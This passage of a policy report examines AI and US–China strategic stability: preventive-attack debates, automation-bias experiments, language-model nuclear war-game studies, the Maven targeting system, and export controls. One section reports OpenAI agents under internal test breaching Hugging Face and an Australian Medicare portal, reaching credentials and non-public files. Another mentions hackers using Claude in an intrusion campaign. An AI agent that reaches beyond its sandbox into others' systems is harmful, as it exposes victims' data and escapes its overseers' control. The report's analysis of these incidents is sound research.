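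Some of the critics would rather make sabotage pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the first Cold War. Secure submarines made nuclear forces more resilient in the same way. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

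Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's project remaining easy to wreck. Which is better depends on what superintelligence could do. If it would let one state dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a resilient project would look like an unstoppable bid for dominance, and the rival would have more reason to attack early. But if nuclear deterrence would survive, as most detailed studies suggest, a state that lost the race would still be safe from conquest, and MAIM would add a risk of war without preventing much.

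### Attacking a nuclear power over software

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. After considering three scenarios, they also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

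The earlier example suggests a reason. A state that alone had AGI might have a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and expect only 0.5 after its rival caught up. Waiting would reduce its chance by 0.4, the same drop the declining state faced in that example, but it would be fighting as the much stronger side and might expect fewer losses. On present trends, the United States is more likely than China to be in that position.

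History gives some support to the view that such preventive attacks are rare. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to stop the Soviet nuclear programme by force. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear facilities, but President Johnson decided against one. Neither country could then have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so something other than fear of nuclear retaliation held the Americans back. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, whereas China now has hundreds.

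Even so, American analysts have begun to discuss attacks on Chinese AI. The CNAS report, written by Jacob Stokes and published in August 2026, urged Washington to rehearse when and how it might act to keep China from reaching AGI, and included strikes on data centres among the options to consider. An OECD incident monitor ran the headline *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), but the report only asked officials to study the option. Chinese planners could still reasonably respond by hiding or protecting their data centres, which would make China's progress harder to see. They also know that such attacks are possible, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States.

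Uncertainty about AGI could encourage or discourage an attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* explains that it might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also deter leaders from taking great risks when the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for experts. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the world, they may make an attack more likely, but few people would want to keep leaders uninformed about such a technology.

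The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that a faster and more open race could be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when neither side knows how close the other is. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, objects that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument works best if both countries reach AGI at about the same time. If one is well ahead, a fast race produces the sudden shift in power that makes an attack tempting. Her argument also depends on the race being open, which it is not when developers redact their best evidence.

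### Whether racing pays

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country. They first set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each number in the table is the value of an outcome to one government, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
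| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both governments race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. The two philosophers then lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of several catastrophes, including preventive war and loss of control. That change alone does not solve the dilemma, because racing still gets a government 1 instead of 0 if its rival races, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back.

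Their case therefore also depends on the claim that winning is worth less than it seems. They suggest that a state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one whose AI is at level 15, but not one that is only a step behind. A rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's model, learn from its outputs or sabotage its data centres. Suppose these doubts reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, below the value of mutual restraint, which is 3. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability s, holding back is worth 3s and racing is worth 2s + (1 − s), so holding back is better when s is above one half. If losing the race is also less disastrous, and worth 0.5 instead of 0, holding back is better when s is above one third.

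The record since 2023 supports the doubts about decisive leads, because Chinese developers have never been more than 14 months behind the US on Epoch AI's index. The acceleration at Anthropic is the best evidence against those doubts, since AI that speeds up research could let the leader widen its lead before anyone can copy its methods.

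## War games and experiments on the speed of decision

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI may have months to decide whether to attack, but in a military crisis its leaders may have only minutes. Many critics of military AI expect it to shorten the time leaders have in a crisis, while other writers think it could give them longer to think. Researchers have tested parts of both claims on human players, officer cadets and language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

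### How automation changes the time to decide

A response to an attack has four steps. Sensors detect something, analysts interpret it, a leader decides what to do, and forces carry out the order. The leader has only the time left after allowing for the other three steps before a response would come too late. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes, sensing and interpreting take 15, and carrying out a launch order takes 8. The leader then has 7 minutes to decide, the most that Brzezinski thought President Carter would have in 1979. If software cuts sensing and interpreting to 5 minutes, the leader has 17.

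The missile's flight time sets D in this example, but in a conventional battle the enemy's speed sets it. Suppose a commander needs ten hours to find and hit an enemy ship, including four hours to decide whether to attack. If software lets the enemy strike within three hours, the commander can no longer spend four hours deciding, even if the staff does everything else instantly.

With more time to check a warning, an officer is more likely to discover that it is false. Suppose an officer has an even chance of exposing a false alarm in every five minutes of checking. Five minutes would then catch 50% of false alarms, ten minutes 75%, 15 minutes 88% and 20 minutes 94%. Cutting the time from ten minutes to five would lower the share caught by 25 percentage points, compared with about six points for a cut from 20 minutes to 15.

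An autonomous weapon fires before anyone has time to question whether it should. A program that only advises a commander leaves the decision to a person, as the Soviet warning computer did with Petrov. But a person in a hurry may accept the advice without checking it, and then has little real control over the decision.

### War games with human players

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a war game in which both people and autonomous systems took part in a conventional conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is dangerous because the change that shows resolve may also remove the person who could stop a mistake. The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals,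 especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

The game was exploratory, and its designers recommended playing more scenarios. It shows that fast machines could plausibly cause escalation, but one game cannot show how often that would happen or whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran a more controlled test in early 2023. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations, designed as a randomised trial, in which players faced a rival great power and were unsure how much it relied on AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. They tended to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, in all cases.

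This result is evidence against the idea that leaders will panic merely because a rival has AI. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the trial varied how advanced the rival's AI was, while RAND's game had fast machines taking part in the fighting. The trial could also have missed a modest effect.

Other games suggest that the prospect of losing puts more pressure on leaders than a lack of time. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) drew on 15 war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to failing and defeat might threaten the Communist Party's rule. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade the Chinese teams from using nuclear weapons. AI could still make such a crisis worse if it made the invasion fail before diplomats could offer Beijing a way out.

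### Whether people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a system's advice even when it is good. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both. The sample represented all adults in seven of the countries, including the United States, but only city dwellers in China and Russia.

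The 2022 survey asked people to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to judge it by its wings and tail. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them a recommendation, said to come from either an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

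People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while people with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. But only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, so the survey is weak evidence about experts.

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

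These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no bad advice to follow. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while cadets got 77%. Taking advice is sensible for someone who is almost guessing, so some of what the study counts as bias may be reasonable doubt about one's own judgment.

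Kahn and colleagues also counted algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, which probably overstates how much people distrust AI. The 516 rounds counted for cadets are nearly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it.

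Rejecting a machine's good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Training people to be more suspicious of machines would not have helped in that case.

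More accurate AI could also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch nine in ten of its errors, so mistakes get through 1% of the time. If a better program is wrong only 2% of the time, but its users become complacent and catch only four in ten errors, mistakes get through 1.2% of the time.

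The cadets' results give some reason to think that training helps. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, which suggests that they considered evidence of reliability. But they were volunteers identifying aircraft in a survey, and no comparable group of Chinese officers took part. Neither experiment gave any participants several minutes to think about the advice, so neither can show how much haste contributed to the errors.

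### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces could also take advice from language models, so several research groups have had such models make decisions in simulated crises. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few of the resulting arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

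Max Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts the same year, in a US–China war game that had no nuclear options. Models and experts chose many of the same actions, but the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for their moves. The simulated discussions lacked real exchanges between players, and the models failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

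In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

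At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies that figure to nuclear threats, but Payne gives it for the use of tactical weapons as well. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the rival. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

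The 95% figure makes the models' individual choices sound more extreme than they were. Games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 moves between the two sides. If each move had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 96% of games would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an internet forum, puts nuclear strikes on military targets, or worse, at no more than 11% of any model's moves.

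The rules also favoured escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Each move at the nuclear level, including threats, had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which always raised the move by one to three steps. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, according to the forum critique. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level and an accident raised its move to all-out war.

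GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the deadline was a limit on turns, which differs from a short warning time. GPT-5.2 didn't have to reason any faster as the deadline approached, but it faced defeat if it waited. Its position was more like that of a government considering a preventive attack, or of the Chinese teams facing defeat over Taiwan, than like Petrov's. Payne also used different crises for the games with deadlines, so the effect of the deadline is hard to separate from the effect of the scenario.

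Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight American and Chinese models on many more cases. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

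The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear response in others. A leader with ten minutes to decide would probably ask only once, and so would not learn that the same question could have produced the opposite advice.

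American and Chinese models did not divide clearly. GLM and DeepSeek, both Chinese, recommended nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended nuclear options least often. The country a model was advising mattered more than the country that built it. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real policy. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

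Small changes in a question can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which a nuclear power faced a rival that could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but 17% in Japanese. Telling the model to reason in Japanese, in an otherwise English prompt, cut launches from 93% to 37%. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in all four languages tested. Touchent did not test Chinese, the obvious next language for studying this rivalry.

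GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the set-up.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play many turns against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed final turn | 100% of games |
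| Touchent | Make one move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some count answers, some games and some runs. But they vary too widely to suggest that GPT-5.2 has a single tendency to use nuclear weapons. Touchent's game excluded deterrence by design, so a high launch rate in it is no evidence of how the model would treat a nuclear-armed rival such as China or the United States.

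League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that much of the escalation comes from the goals researchers give the models. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let AI players choose their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so their result supports running a larger experiment but doesn't settle the question.

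Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy emphasize threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model could have learned coercive behavior that appears only when someone tells it to win.

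### What simulated crises leave out

Models and human players suffer no harm when they lose a simulated war, but real leaders could lose their lives and their countries. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions, which no model did in any of Payne's games. The models or the rules of the games may explain this difference, but either way the games are a poor guide to how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons.

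Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the crisis at hand. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on thousands of accounts of the Cuban missile crisis may likewise reproduce its ending in a similar scenario. The model's judgment would then seem better than it is until a crisis without precedent occurred.

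In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no war game run with language models should inform military planning or policy unless outsiders can audit the case for its safety. One danger is that the same model may choose a country's moves and decide their results, so its mistakes become facts in the game. Matlin would use such games only to find failures in AI advisers before anyone relies on them. Payne is more hopeful that simulations can improve the theory of deterrence, but he too wants researchers to calibrate them against human behaviour first.

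Neither the United States nor China is known to let a model decide on nuclear use, and both have said that people will keep control. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such systems already advise strategists. It is therefore important to know how a model's advice affects the officials who receive it. A model that suggests nuclear threats in a fifth of its answers may be harmless if officials discard the suggestions, or harmful if they come to see such threats as normal. Studies of models alone cannot show which will happen, and the aircraft experiments tested advice on a much simpler choice. Jensen and colleagues name the effect of such advice on officials as a subject for future research.

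### Whether AI could buy time

Optimists hope that AI would sort warning data faster and leave people more time to judge them. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, suggests that AI could also help leaders understand how a conflict might escalate, but insists that they must never let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues' results weaken that suggestion, because a model that changes its recommendation from one attempt to the next is a doubtful guide to escalation. AI is better suited to checking sensors, which is a narrower task.

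Faster checking might have helped in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Officers needed several minutes to confirm that no satellite or radar had detected an attack, and software that compared every sensor automatically could have done so within seconds.

An AI check would have had to read the sensors directly, because one that relied on the faulty computers' output would have reported the same imaginary missiles. Suppose officers miss 10% of false alarms and an AI check that uses separate data also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of false alarms get past both. If the officers just accept the AI's result, 10% get through, the same as if the officers had worked alone. The time-saving argument therefore depends on people resisting automation bias when they are most rushed.

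It also depends on what governments do with the time they save. Kahn and colleagues report that American forces in the war against Iran used AI to bring targeting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped them strike thousands of targets in a short period. Much of the time saved was evidently used to attack faster. This is to be expected in conventional war, where a commander who spends the extra hours thinking may give the enemy a chance to fire first.

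The hopeful view is more plausible for nuclear warning, because a missile takes just as long to arrive however quickly its target interprets the data. Faster interpretation would therefore leave leaders more time to decide, and Washington and Beijing could each use that time without giving the other an advantage. In a war over Taiwan, however, conventional and nuclear decisions could overlap. If fast conventional strikes hit China's nuclear forces by mistake, Chinese leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the attack was deliberate.

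## What systems in use show about dual-use AI

The software that sped up American targeting in Iran included Claude, the Anthropic model that many companies use to write programs and look for security flaws. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against more than 30 organisations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*. When companies, soldiers and spies use the same product, a government will struggle to tell whether a rival's progress in AI is commercial or military.

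### Why dual use matters more than with nuclear weapons

Nuclear technology is also dual-use, but inspectors can measure whether uranium is closer to civilian or military grade. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%. Each bomb also needs its own material, and inspectors treat 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one. An AI model, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, although running many copies takes a lot of compute.

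Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign programme is military. It then finds uranium enriched to 90%, which 90% of military programmes would produce but only 1% of civilian ones. The chance that the programme is military rises to 96%. If the service instead finds a large new data centre, which 95% of military programmes and 90% of civilian ones would build, the chance rises only to 21%, so its judgement still depends almost entirely on how suspicious it was at the start.

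Military planners tend to prepare for what a rival could do, because intentions can change. They may therefore count a rival's whole AI industry as military potential, even though private companies build the models and sell them mostly to civilians. Drones raise the same problem. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Chinese state-owned company calls drone swarms valuable to both defence and civilian industry. Chinese factories can make a million or more cheap drones a year, while American ones make tens of thousands, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*. American planners may see those factories as military potential, much as Chinese planners may see American data centres.

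Some first Cold War technology was just as ambiguous, including the rocket that launched Sputnik. But governments owned these rockets and had few of them, so each side could watch the other's launch sites.

### American forces and the Maven system

The US military's main AI system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system combines satellite pictures, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data in one display. It can list possible targets, rank them, and propose which unit and weapon should strike each. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to sort drone footage, and the system has included Claude since late 2024.

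Maven had more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, when the Pentagon moved to give it permanent funding (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, says AI reduced the time for some work from hours or days to seconds. He also promises that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

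The value of such a decision depends partly on how much time people have to make it. An American intelligence chief said that Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. With Maven, about 20 people in one army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person team from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target. Commanders don't have to run the system at full speed, and nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target in Iran.

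On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but entered them in a system that did not feed the database. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target without correcting the mistake. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site.

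It is unclear how much AI was to blame. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. In March, officials had told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left only days to approve more than 1,000 targets. Most plausibly, the staff were rushed and trusted the system to do a check it was not doing, which is a form of automation bias.

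Adding reviewers might not have helped, since extra checks catch little when they all rely on the same wrong database entry. A similar mistake could be much worse in a war with China. Suppose a Chinese base switched some of its DF-26 missiles from conventional to nuclear warheads, and an American database still listed them as conventional. Every reviewer could approve a strike on the missiles without knowing it would hit China's nuclear deterrent.

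American law treats decisions about targets and launches as "inherently governmental", according to an abridged copy of the Maven article on SoylentNews (2026). But the same article quotes the intelligence chief's plan to start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. Someone can have sole authority to fire and still depend on a machine for everything they know about the target. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

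A rival also can't rely on AI companies to limit military use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Trump administration ordered every agency to stop using the company's products. Hours later, American forces used Claude for planning and targeting support in Iran, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). The Pentagon has since turned to other companies, including OpenAI.

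### What documents reveal about Chinese military AI

China has not fought a war since the late 1970s, so evidence about its military AI comes mainly from documents and parades. In October 2025 a Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post, reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, whose chatbot is popular with civilians. The state arms company Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on support missions. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help.

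Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. The claimed speed, about 200 scenarios a second, is too fast for anyone to check the system's reasoning while it runs.

In a larger study, three Georgetown University researchers examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from three years. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA was testing AI for finding targets on land, at sea and in space, for cyber defence and for making deepfakes. It was also investing in undersea sensors and vehicles to eventually track American submarines worldwide. The physics of the ocean makes this very difficult, but American planners who expect China to succeed could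 still respond as if their second strike were in danger.

Tenders show what an army wants to buy, and patents may never become working weapons, so these documents are better evidence of China's aims than of its abilities. The evidence on Maven, by contrast, comes from a war.

Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep people in control of weapons, but outsiders know little about how Chinese officers review a machine's advice. In November 2026, writers in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, argued that drone warfare moved too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let officers in the field decide for themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

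The Party's distrust might keep decisions with senior people, which would slow Chinese forces but preserve human review, or it might lead the leadership to trust software more than its own officers. The Georgetown researchers found some support for the second possibility. They think Chinese leaders fear that a fast war would overwhelm their commanders and hope AI can make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience.

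### OpenAI's agents in other organisations' systems

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involved AI agents that nobody had told to attack anyone. The first to become public was at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The other was at an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
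|---|---|---|
| First known access | July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| What the agents reached | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Public and non-public files |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, during a review in August |
| When the victim learned the source | 21 July, five days after announcing the intrusion | 10 September, 84 days after the first access |
| When the public learned the source | 21 July | 24 September |

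Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent whose owner the company could not identify. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and reported the intrusion to the police. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had been responsible while undergoing an internal test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

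The Australian case took longer to surface. OpenAI notified the agency through a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to tell the national cyber security centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

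The known damage was small, and both victims were in countries friendly to the United States, so they had little reason to suspect that Washington was behind the intrusion. A Chinese ministry would have good reason to suspect Washington if it found an American company's AI agent in its files.

### Telling an accident from an attack

An AI agent can work through computers in several countries without leaving a trail to its origin, whereas a missile's flight path reveals roughly where it came from. Investigators would want to know which model acted, who was running it and what instructions it had. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) points out that Hugging Face could not identify the model at first. The instructions are even harder to discover because they are in the operator's own records.

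Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* lists three suspects in such a case: a criminal group, a state, or a laboratory running a test. The intruder's targets can help to tell them apart. Copying military plans is more suspicious than reading health statistics, and an intruder that enters ten defence ministries in a week probably has a purpose. But an agent can end up in sensitive files without hostile orders, and a skilled spy will try to make an intrusion look accidental.

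Open-weight models make attacks harder to attribute because anyone can run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a log of their use. An attack that uses a Chinese model may come from outside China, just as Chinese hackers used an American model in 2025.

A rival's claim that an intrusion was accidental is less reassuring in a crisis, when a deliberate attack is more likely to begin with. Suppose a rival would make this claim after 90% of real accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks. In quiet times, a government might put the chance that an intrusion is deliberate at 10%, and the claim should lower that to 7%. In a crisis, it might start at 50%, and the claim would lower its estimate only to 40%. If the rival instead provided records that a real accident would produce 90% of the time and an attacker could forge only 5% of the time, the crisis estimate would fall from 50% to 5%.

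The exact numbers don't matter much, but they show why a hotline call between governments would be of limited use without evidence from the company. That evidence would also have to come quickly. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so an explanation that took 84 days would have come far too late, and even five days would have been a long time.

Doubt about who is responsible weakens deterrence here, as it does with covert sabotage, because a state could blame its own attack on a rogue agent. In a hypothetical case from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a government finds that someone has been stealing defence data for months with widely available AI tools. Some officials see the theft as preparation for war, while others fear retaliating against the wrong country.

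There are good reasons not to exaggerate this danger. States usually keep their cyber operations below the level that would provoke serious escalation, as Just Security observes, and they have tolerated a great deal of spying from one another. They also had powerful hackers before AI. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude automated 80% to 90% of the Chinese campaign, but adds that China already had lasting access to American systems. An agent in a health portal will not start a war. The serious risk is an agent in a missile-warning or command network during a confrontation over Taiwan, where an accident would look like the first step of a disarming strike, though no such incident is known.

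### Withholding technology, then and now

If a rival can turn commercial technology into weapons, one response is to refuse to sell it. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep arms, nuclear equipment and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom, which eventually had 17 members, was not based on a treaty, and any member could veto an exception. China faced stricter limits than the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain stopped applying the stricter limits so that it could trade with China.

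CoCom slowed the flow of technology but did not stop it. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. American politicians were furious when the sale became public in 1987. Analysts still disagree about how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines were already getting quieter. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994.

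The American chip rules are the closest modern equivalent. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, in order to slow China's military modernisation. It tightened the rules a year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. But Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

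A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it gives a Chinese-headquartered company computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than 1% of the 100,000 or more chips in the largest training clusters. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

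Both governments have also tried to control AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps.

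| Control | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Arms, nuclear equipment, advanced industrial goods | Companies in member states that broke the rules |
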